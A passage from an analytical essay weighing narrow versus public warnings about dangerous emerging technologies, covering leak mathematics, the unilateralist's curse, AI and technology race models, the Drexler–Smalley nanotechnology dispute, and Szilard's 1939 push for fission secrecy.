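Real leaks are not independent. Somebody who hears a secret may pass it on in confidence, which increases n without the person who gave the warning knowing. The value of q probably also depends on the secret. Bostrom suggests that a country's military discoveries may leak faster the further it gets ahead of its enemies, and the Manhattan Project did leak to the Soviet Union.

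If a leaked warning had the same effects as a broad one, the possibility of a leak would make the choice between narrow and broad warnings matter less, but would not change which one is better according to the inequality. The answer can change if a leaked warning is worse than an open one, for example because people feel deceived. In the second example above, the narrow warning was better by 2 units. To cancel that advantage, a leak would have to do about 19 units more damage than an open announcement if ten people hear the warning, but only a little over 1 unit more if a hundred do. A narrow warning is therefore much easier to defend for a meeting of ten people than for a conference.

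### The unilateralist's curse

People also disclose secrets deliberately, because they think it is right. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most think publishing the discovery would be too risky. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

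The general problem arises when each of several people can take some action alone and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the action's value, with some error. If they act on their own estimates, the action happens as soon as one person thinks it is worthwhile, so the most optimistic person decides for the group. The average estimate may be accurate, but the highest tends to be too high, and more so in larger groups. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

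In the mathematical version, an action has a true value V and N people each see V plus a random error. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, and V is negative, the chance that somebody wrongly acts is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one person makes the mistake is 16% with one person, about 50% with four and about 58% with five. None of them has to be selfish or reckless for this to happen. The problem mostly disappears when the action is worth taking, because a few timid people don't prevent it if somebody else goes ahead.

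The leak formula also applies here, with 16% in place of 1%. Four conscientious people who disagree about whether to make a secret public are about as likely to disclose it as 69 people who each have a 1% chance of letting it slip. Someone planning a narrow warning should therefore worry at least as much about whether the listeners agree with the plan as about whether they are discreet.

The unilateralist's curse applies to private warnings too. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out he confided in colleagues, and according to Bostrom et al. this started Britain's atomic bomb project. They think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to confide in them.

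Building has the same problem as disclosing. If ten laboratories know how to build something dangerous, the one that thinks it safest will build it first. A narrow warning may reduce this risk by making each laboratory more pessimistic, but it may also increase it by telling more laboratories that the technology is possible. Suppose four laboratories could build a technology with a true value of −1, which gives the 50% chance above. If a warning lowers every laboratory's estimate by 1 but raises the number of capable laboratories to ten, the chance that somebody builds it falls to about 21%. It would take about 30 laboratories to bring it back to 50%. A persuasive warning can therefore reduce the risk even if it attracts some new builders, but an unpersuasive one that attracts any increases it.

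Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their reasoning with each other first, although if a discovery is dangerous, whether to share it may be what they disagree about. They could demand stronger evidence before acting. If the true values of acting and the errors in estimating them both follow a standard normal distribution, the only person able to act should do so whenever they estimate the value to be above zero. If two people are able to act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four are, for an estimate above 1. They could also hold a vote, or imagine one, and accept the result.

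Holding a vote requires deciding who should take part. If only those able to act can vote, Cremer and Kemp's objection to small groups of experts applies to the vote too. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not settle it. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to consult others before speaking, but it does not show that technologists are the right people to consult.

History also poses a difficulty for the philosophers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of the people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. The philosophers concede that it is "not at all clear" that more conformity would have improved the past, and a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession against them. They reply that people may remember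 the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, also discussed the worry that a norm of conformity would help groups that are already powerful to coordinate. Their example was a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would prefer to see fall apart. Outsiders could reasonably have the same worry about a private circle of companies that know about a danger, even though it is not a cartel.

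Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often already deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch dangerous drugs. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, where nobody will correct a mistake later. Early warnings are mostly about technologies of this kind.

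### Races between builders

The people who receive a narrow warning may be competing with each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful artificial intelligence, and suggests that the model also fits other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever finishes first.

Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A disaster gives every team 0. With an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who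 wins, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is low, reducing safety does more to help a team win than capability does.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

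| Race | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everybody's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Each team can then see that dropping one precaution will probably not change who wins, so it has less reason to drop it. If everybody's capability is public, the leader knows how close its nearest rival is and has to cut safety until the rival would no longer gain by cutting further. At an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. In the second row, where enmity and µ are both low, full publicity is still safer than private knowledge.

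The information in the model is about who is ahead, so this result does not show that warning technologists about the danger would be harmful. Every team in the model already knows exactly how much risk each shortcut carries, and technologists would need to know about the danger before they could behave like those teams at all. The result is still a reason to be careful about how to deliver a warning, since rivals who meet may learn that they are nearly level. New competitors may matter more than either kind of information. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, going from two ignorant teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%.

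Later models disagree about whether ignorance is safer. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that compete over a dangerous military technology. It finds that learning a rival's capability makes states compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. But in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a wide gap may be less safe than models of rational states predict.

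The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh instead let two firms keep developing a technology until each decides to stop for good. A more advanced technology earns more but brings a higher risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk stops growing only when both have stopped. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, neither will go past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If the news travels too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Information about what rivals are doing therefore usually makes this race safer. But when firms only partly trust each other, slightly faster news can make things worse, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop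 first.

Their model also gives some support to warning builders about the danger itself. In one example, two firms compete for shares of a prize, and the latest stopping point is about 3.5 units of development. Doubling the hazard lowers it to about 1.7. A warning that convinced both firms that the technology was twice as dangerous as they had thought would have the same effect, provided each knew the other was convinced. Warning only one firm in private would not have this effect.

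In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can pause while safety research catches up and then start again. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only restraint when it is high. In between, either can last, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument about states: a state that races may convince its opponents that they have to race too. A warning that describes a race as inevitable could have this effect even if all its claims about the danger are true. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

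These results make it harder to leave policymakers out. Firms can publish their own progress, but rivals will more readily believe an inspector with legal powers than a competitor. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a certain market size firms race even though they expect to end up worse off. They list measures that could help in some circumstances, including regulation of resources and cautious public entry into the market, which technologists could not provide by themselves. Private bargains are sometimes enough. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and both have reasons to comply without enforcement.

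### Which numbers decide the answer

Small errors can change the answer that the inequality gives. Starting from the first example, in which a broad warning was better, each of these changes would reverse it with the other numbers held fixed:

| Quantity | Value in the example | A narrow warning becomes better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| s, technologists succeed alone | 30% | above 40% |
| g, public attention adds effective control | 20% | below 17% |
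| c, public attention brings crude control | 30% | above 35% |
| B, benefit that crude control destroys | 40 | above 47 |
| H, expected harm if nobody acts | 100 | below 86 |

Nobody knows these numbers to within a few percentage points for a technology that does not exist yet, so modellers mostly choose them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and *To regulate or not* (2019) used a model because there was too little data to predict how a race for AI would go. Experience with simulations does not seem to help much. The organisers of a role-playing game about AI races wrote in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) that they had come to "oscillate between pessimism and optimism" about the outcome.

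The size of the harm, H, is probably the most uncertain number, and a small chance of a very large harm can greatly raise its average. If there is a 90% chance that H is 50 and a 10% chance that it is 5,000, its average is 545. The left side of the inequality is then about 76 and the right side is 12, so the public should hear of the danger even though the harm is probably small.

The harm done by speeding up a race also grows with H. When H is very large compared with the benefits at stake, crude control hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether (1 − s) × g is larger than a, the fraction by which public attention increases the expected harm. With the numbers in the first example, keeping quiet would be better only if a were more than about 14%. For the worst dangers, anyone deciding whether to tell the public should therefore worry less about foolish rules and more about whether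 publicity will start or speed up dangerous projects. This effect is very difficult to measure, because nobody can count the projects that began only because of the publicity.

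## Nanotechnology: a public warning from the start

*Engines of Creation* is one of the few examples of a broad warning about a technology that did not exist yet. Several people who took part in the debate later said that the warning alarmed the public, that leading scientists disowned the subject to protect their funding, and that research suffered as a result. If they are right, the case supports telling only technologists. But most of them had a stake in the matter, and a simpler explanation for the scientists' behaviour is that many of them thought the machines could not work.

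### Molecular manufacturing and grey goo

Molecular manufacturing, which its supporters now usually call atomically precise manufacturing, would make products by putting molecules together in planned positions. Ordinary factories cut, melt and mould material, moving enormous numbers of atoms at once. In *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), notes by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Drexler describes a "nanofactory" that could fit on a desk. It would take in simple, cheap chemicals. Tiny mechanical devices would guide reactive molecules into place to bond, and larger devices would assemble the resulting blocks into bigger parts. A data file would determine the product, as in a 3D printer.

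A nanofactory could also make the parts for another nanofactory. Drexler estimated that this might take about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, given enough energy and cooling. Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, points out in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) that even a factory that took a day to copy itself could become a billion factories in a month. Thirty daily doublings would multiply the original number by about 1.07 billion.

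In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined microscopic "assemblers" that would work in swarms, and "replicators", assemblers that could copy themselves. Grey goo is what might be left if replicators escaped and turned living things into more replicators. In a passage that the Foresight Institute reproduces, Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

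A desktop nanofactory could not do this by accident. A printer that could print every part of another printer would still need somebody to fill it with paper. Phoenix says grey goo would also need a factory small enough to move around, a chemical processor and a computer on the same scale, and a way to gather materials from its surroundings. It would have no practical use, although he thinks somebody will probably try to make it eventually.

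He worries more about weapons, such as mosquito-like machines that deliver poison. A country with a large lead could produce new weapons so quickly that its rivals might be tempted to attack before they fell further behind.

The word "nanotechnology" also has a much less alarming meaning, the science of materials and devices smaller than about 100 nanometres, or 100 billionths of a metre. By 2004 shoppers could buy improved sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers made with it. It raises familiar questions, such as whether tiny particles are toxic when inhaled. Many of the later arguments were so bitter partly because people used the same word for research on new materials and for machines that might consume the world.

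### The book and the researchers it inspired

Drexler (2004) explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for a British education newspaper, why he had described the dangers of nanotechnology alongside its benefits. He had feared that the public would be so excited by the prospect of curing cancer or giving up fossil fuels that it would ignore the risks, so he sketched a worst case that he expected to cause some discomfort.

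The book also proposed precautions. According to the Foresight Institute, they included sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments, assemblers that could make only approved products, and open development by a large consortium so that nobody would suspect a secret weapons programme. Foresight International's review, *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, credited Drexler with not hiding the dangers.

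But he did not ask anyone to stop. In 2003 he wrote that he had argued from the beginning that the United States and its allies must pursue research vigorously because the technology could be abused. He added that failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament. The danger was therefore part of his case for building the technology, and a government that accepted this argument would have had a reason to race.

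The Foresight Institute encouraged builders as well as warning them. From 1993 it gave prizes for progress towards building with atomic precision, and it offered $250,000 to the first team to build a working robotic arm and a computing device at the nanoscale. Thirty years after the book appeared, nobody had claimed the money.

The book's most important reader was probably Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996. He later told Drexler, in a letter published in Chemical & Engineering News, that reading it in 1991 was "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology" (Baum, 2003). Peterson told Wiblin that, as she understood it, Smalley gave copies to Rice's trustees and persuaded them to set money aside for the field. MIT Technology Review later described him as the director of a new $33 million centre for nanoscale research at Rice.

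A broad warning can therefore draw technologists into a field as well as alarm them. In this case the effect was probably harmless, because Smalley mostly studied carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that have little to do with grey goo. It also seems to have taken a popular book to reach him. Drexler had published a technical paper on molecular engineering in a scientific journal ten years before Smalley read *Engines of Creation*, but Smalley credited the book. A technical paper may not be enough to warn technologists.

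### Rules that researchers wrote for themselves

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and a sister organisation held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, to work out how researchers could develop nanotechnology safely. Twelve people took part, including Drexler, Peterson and Merkle. The workshop produced the Foresight Guidelines, which went through many later revisions. In the sixth draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) argues that some controls would come eventually, so researchers should adopt sensible ones themselves instead of waiting for outsiders to impose them.

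The draft describes ways to make a self-copying machine safe by design. In a "broadcast architecture", the machine carries no instructions and has to receive encrypted ones from outside. In a "vitamin architecture", it depends on a substance that does not exist in nature, so it could not keep working if it escaped. The Guidelines also advise against designs that could evolve or use living things as raw material.

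These are the kind of precautions that a narrow warning is supposed to produce, but they came from people who had warned everybody. Telling the public did not stop technologists from thinking about safer designs. It is much harder to say whether the Guidelines had any effect on safety, because breaking them required machines that nobody could build. Jacobstein also warned that researchers would ignore guidelines they found too restrictive.

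### From Joy's essay to *Prey*

In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a 20,000-word essay in Wired magazine. Joy (2000) wrote that he had become anxious in 1998 after meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference. According to a news report republished by IATP, an agricultural policy institute, his main fear was that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups or even individuals cause terrible accidents and abuses.

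Joy wanted researchers to give up work on self-replicating technologies, a policy he called "relinquishment". In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight would be better.

Joy, like Drexler, was a technologist who chose to address the public. His essay appeared in the year the American government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research, so people who hoped for federal funding had a reason to dislike the essay.

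Two years later, Crichton published *Prey*, a novel that University of Toronto Magazine summarises as the story of swarms of tiny flying robots that evolve, infect people and cause them to melt. Drexler had supplied the idea in 1986, but readers could picture Crichton's robots much more easily than a general warning about replicators.

### Smalley's objections

In September 2001, Smalley answered in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American. According to the line beneath the title, people would "never" see the tiny robots Drexler envisaged.

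Smalley had two main objections. An assembler that picked up atoms one at a time would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around the place where a bond was forming. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into such a small space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in chosen positions, while the atoms inside each molecule stayed attached to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, molecular machines in living cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

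Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison and used it against him. If an assembler needed tools like enzymes, it would also need water, because enzymes work in water. Living things can make wood and bone this way, but not steel or a crystal of silicon. Smalley asked Drexler what kind of chemistry would work without water.

Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would do the job that a liquid does in ordinary chemistry, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley replied that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He expected that very few products could be made reliably this way.

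In Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, Drexler's supporters pointed out that Smalley was wrong to say that enzymes always need water. Chemists had reported in 1984 that many enzymes also work in other liquids, and some can act on vapours. This correction seems fair, but it does not answer Smalley's broader question of how many useful things anyone could build by mechanically positioning molecules. Drexler pointed to calculations and to his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), but a calculation that one reaction should work falls far short of showing that a factory would work.

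In the last letter, Smalley turned from chemistry to the public and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children". He had recently spoken to about 700 school students in Houston, hundreds of whom had written essays on why they were "nanogeeks". He read the best 30. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them.

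Thirty prize essays by young enthusiasts are weak evidence about public opinion. Later experiments that gave only some volunteers information about nanotechnology are better evidence. But the letter shows that Smalley was worried about fear as well as chemistry.

### Where the money went

The National Nanotechnology Initiative funded a wide range of research but, according to the Foresight Institute, spent nothing directly on molecular manufacturing. None of the two dozen talks at the Initiative's 2003 conference discussed it. The Institute acknowledged that some of the research would probably help indirectly. Drexler counted work on proteins and on moving single atoms as progress towards his goal.

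His supporters hoped that Congress would at least have the idea examined. An early version of the nanotechnology act of 2003 called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The New Atlantis reports that the final version called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field, admitted to a reporter that the Alliance had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the feasibility study.

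The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, then mocked those who complained about it and called the ideas of Drexler's supporters "comic relief". The New Atlantis asked, reasonably, why someone so sure the ideas were nonsense would not welcome a study to disprove them. One possible answer is that a company selling stain-resistant trousers gains nothing from an official report on self-copying machines, whatever the report concludes. The lobbying is good evidence that companies wanted to avoid being associated with Drexler, but not that they secretly thought he was right.

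Phoenix told GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that many leaders of the field, including those of the Initiative and the Alliance, had turned against molecular manufacturing. He said they feared that its perceived risks would lead policymakers to cut funding for all nanotechnology. Scientists who worked on it saw their careers suffer. He estimated that by 2014 the world was spending only about $1 million a year on it, not counting any secret projects.

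### What Drexler would have changed

In June 2004, Drexler and Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not require self-replicating machines. The Institute of Physics announced it with a press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), and some newspapers published confused reports. Drexler complained that the Sydney Morning Herald had reported him as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that people might use it to make powerful weapons.

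When people asked Drexler what he would do differently if he could go back 20 years, he still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks. But he would have chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo". He suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which few headline writers would have wanted to use. He would also have begun describing a desktop factory, with a fan and small rubber feet, sooner, so that people did not imagine swarms of tiny insects.

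He regretted how he gave the warning, not whom he gave it to. We can partly test whether a calmer picture would have helped, because he adopted one quite early. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a popular book that Drexler and Peterson published with Gayle Pergamit in 1991, describes an imaginary automated factory full of conveyor belts and robot arms. Eleven years later, Crichton still wrote about swarms. A dull description may not displace a frightening one people have already heard, although it might have done better if it had come first.

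A duller warning would also have had a drawback, because Drexler wanted people's attention and the name he regretted, "grey goo", was very good at getting it. The risk he considered most serious in 2004, competing countries deliberately using powerful machines, is more plausible than grey goo but much less memorable.

### Fear of alarm or doubt about the science

The claim that the warning backfired requires four steps to be true. The warning frightened people, leading scientists expected that fear to cost them money, they rejected molecular manufacturing for that reason, and the research then received little funding. The third step matters most, because if scientists rejected the idea simply because they thought it was wrong, a quieter warning would have made little difference.

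Most of the witnesses took part in the dispute:

| Witness | Explanation | Connection to the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Efforts to escape the fear of grey goo led scientists to deny his ideas falsely | Defending his own proposals |
| Peterson, speaking to Wiblin | Smalley objected to public talk of dangers, and probably not to feasibility | Co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler |
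| Phoenix, speaking to GiveWell | Leaders feared cuts, and there was scepticism about feasibility | Advocate of the research and Drexler's co-author |
| Smalley | The chemistry could not work, and the warnings scared children | Leading advocate of federal nanotechnology research, and founder of a nanotube company |
| Baum | Smalley had scientific objections and also feared losing public support | Journalist at a chemists' magazine |
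| The New Atlantis | Companies did not want the public to associate them with Drexler | No obvious stake, but sympathetic to Drexler |

Peterson's account is hard to accept. Smalley wrote to Drexler that he had given reasons why an assembler "cannot be built", and he filled most of two letters with chemistry. He may have been wrong, but he was clearly arguing about feasibility. Baum's explanation, that Smalley had both motives, fits the letters better and comes from someone with less to gain.

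Doubt also seems to have come before the public alarm. Whole Earth Review's *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) referred to a "cult of Nanotechnology" a decade before Joy's essay. In the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* (1997), an interviewee said the two main problems were fat fingers and sticky fingers, the objection that Smalley made famous four years later. Phoenix dates the damage to scientists' careers from the mid-1990s. The National Nanotechnology Initiative did not exist until 2000, so fear of losing its funding cannot explain how the damage began.

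Other scientists shared Smalley's doubts. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, argued in 2001 that people who wanted to build nanomachines should learn from biology and chemistry instead of mechanical engineering, according to *The Evolution of Nanomachinery* (csy, 2001), a post on the technology site Slashdot. Drexler complained in a 2004 letter that no scientist would endorse Smalley's argument about water, but he conceded that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions. The letter appears in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (Foresight Institute, 2004).

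Fear could still have been a cause, because all these doubts date from after 1986, when the book introduced grey goo, and the scientists who expressed them could already have heard the warning. The Foresight Institute says the image of indestructible swarms was a major obstacle to scientists taking Drexler seriously, because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. It says they also did not want people to expect medical miracles that they had no idea how to produce. A book that promised the miracles without mentioning the dangers would probably have met much of the same disbelief.

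The two motives may have strengthened each other. A chemist who is sure a danger is imaginary will see any funding lost to public concern about it as pure waste, so Smalley's doubts about the science are part of the reason the warnings annoyed him so much. Joy's essay probably did not create those doubts, but it gave him and others a reason to express them loudly and to make sure Congress did not confuse their work with Drexler's.

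It is also unclear whether molecular manufacturing lost funding overall. If The New Atlantis was right that Congress had Drexler's vision in mind when it voted for nanotechnology research, his book helped create the funding he later failed to get. If he had warned only technologists, he might have avoided the quarrel, but there might also have been no national programme.

### Whether the public demanded strict control

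Some people did call for restrictions. The law professor Glenn Reynolds, who had attended the Monterey workshop, reported in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* that the activists Jeremy Rifkin and Kirkpatrick Sale had denounced nanotechnology. Joy wanted to stop part of the research. In 2004, The New Atlantis wrote that some critics had called for a complete moratorium and that people had feared very few technologies so much in advance.

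But elected politicians did not do what the critics asked. Congress passed the 2003 act more than three years after Joy's essay and a year after *Prey*. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* reports that the act authorised nearly $3.7 billion for research and development. It also paid for studies of the ethical, legal and social questions, which seems a modest response to a threat to all life. One congressman, Michael Burgess of Texas, welcomed the move "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication", treating the feature that frightened Joy as a reason to fund the technology.

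The backlash was therefore mostly a prediction. Leon Fuerth, who had been Vice President Gore's national security adviser, told a Foresight gathering in 2002 that most Americans would not passively watch an elite transform itself with new technology, and that the whole country would debate the matter. Smalley expected fear to threaten research. Drexler also expected a destructive backlash, but thought false reassurance would cause it, and twenty years later neither man's prediction looks very accurate.

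Smalley's defenders could reply that there was no backlash because he and others had calmed people down. This is possible, but, as Peterson said of her own work, there is no control case to check it against. However, the reassurance did not need to be very effective if politicians were already enthusiastic. A public warning leads to premature restrictions only if somebody imposes them, and the government was funding the research.

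The restriction that did happen came from inside the field, without legislation. Researchers and companies who expected trouble tried to separate themselves from the most speculative work. This was crude because it put scientists off a subject without an independent review of whether it was feasible or dangerous, but it left the rest of nanotechnology alone. Whether it did harm depends on whether molecular manufacturing is possible and how people would have used it. The delay may have been the best result of the whole affair if the technology would have led to an arms race, but it was harmful if the technology would have cured diseases. If molecular manufacturing cannot work, little was lost.

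Reynolds considered three policies for nanotechnology: prohibition, restriction to the military, and modest regulation alongside civilian research. He preferred to discuss them early because he thought it would become harder to think carefully as the technology came closer and the debate grew more intense. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Drexler also wanted the discussion to start early, but could hardly imagine it having much political influence until more people understood the technology and thought it feasible.

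### Forty years after the warning

In January 2015, Drexler did not expect anyone to build a nanofactory within ten years, although he thought a well-organised project might manage it. As of 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated one. Laboratories can move single atoms and build small machines from molecules such as DNA, but they cannot turn cheap chemicals into finished products with these methods.

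Regulators have meanwhile concentrated on tiny particles rather than molecular manufacturing. Jacobstein expected in 2006 that governments would handle the particles' risks by extending existing health, safety and environmental rules, and the European Union has done roughly this. Since 2020 it has required companies that register chemicals to give separate information about their nanoscale forms. These rules concern whether a powder is safe to breathe or swallow, and do not depend on anything Drexler wrote about replicators. No country appears to have a law aimed specifically at molecular manufacturing.

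## Nuclear fission and recombinant DNA: scientists who warned one another first

Drexler told the general public about nanotechnology before most scientists had taken an interest in it. The physicists who realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb, and the biologists who learned in the early 1970s to join genes from different organisms, told their colleagues first. The physicists' warnings eventually led them to stop publishing their results, but they also told governments, which treated the danger as a reason to build the bomb. The biologists' warnings led them to pause some of their work and write safety rules. Other people who later took up the question mostly let the research go ahead.

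### Szilard's attempts to keep fission quiet

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium nucleus in two. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. If it also releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the process can sustain itself as a chain reaction, which causes an explosion if it is fast enough.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been looking for a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. The historian Spencer Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, recounts that Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would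 not work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and suspected he wanted the patent for the money. Szilard complained that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late. This is more or less the dilemma that Collingridge described in his 1980 book.

Katja Grace studied Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, which nobody had independently checked. She found it unclear whether Szilard meant his patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but the patent did neither.

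When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep their work on it secret. "Nuts!" Fermi replied. He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that it was cautious to play down the possibility, whereas Szilard thought it was cautious to assume one would happen.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist in Paris, that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that he might later send a cable about withholding results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, describing his own work on fission, but he did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

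The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and finished writing it up on the day German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, pressed for secrecy. Fermi disliked it but accepted the majority's view, and asked the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, to delay their papers. When he saw the French article, he decided there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the most important number, how many neutrons each fission releases.

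At the end of March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban a detailed plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them until it was safe to publish. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The editor of the Physical Review, a rival team in Washington and two prominent British physicists agreed to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

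### Why Joliot published

Joliot's team turned the plan down in early April. According to Weart, Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought nuclear power stations were much closer than bombs. They feared that anyone who broke the agreement would take the credit, and with it the money for further research. They also doubted that manuscripts could circulate in four countries without reaching Germany.

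The way the warning reached Joliot's group did not help. As far as they knew, the proposal came only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. They had also read a news release that wrongly described their discovery as confirming one already announced in Washington. They cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard explained that the Washington result was a different and harmless one, but Joliot still decided to publish.

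On 22 April the French team reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so their paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. According to Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) in *Nuclear Fission*, governments heard about it within days. Two German chemists wrote to their War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. On 26 April a British minister asked colleagues to secure Belgium's uranium, and on 29 April German officials held a conference on fission and decided to collect all the uranium in Germany.

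Szilard's plan therefore failed because one group that could publish refused to join. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, but besides being more optimistic than the others about the danger, Joliot didn't trust them to keep the agreement, and Fermi's letter had given him good reason not to.

It is harder to say how much would have changed if he had agreed. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment in March 1939, so they might have kept the number of neutrons secret for some time. But the idea of a bomb was already public. Badash and colleagues found an article connecting fission with explosives as early as 11 February. In May a New York Times journalist wrote that a tiny amount of one kind of uranium could wipe out New York City. In June a physicist in Berlin published a paper describing an exceedingly violent explosion. An agreement might have delayed the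 German and British projects by some months, but it could not have hidden the possibility of a bomb, which was the reason for starting them.

### How American journals fell silent

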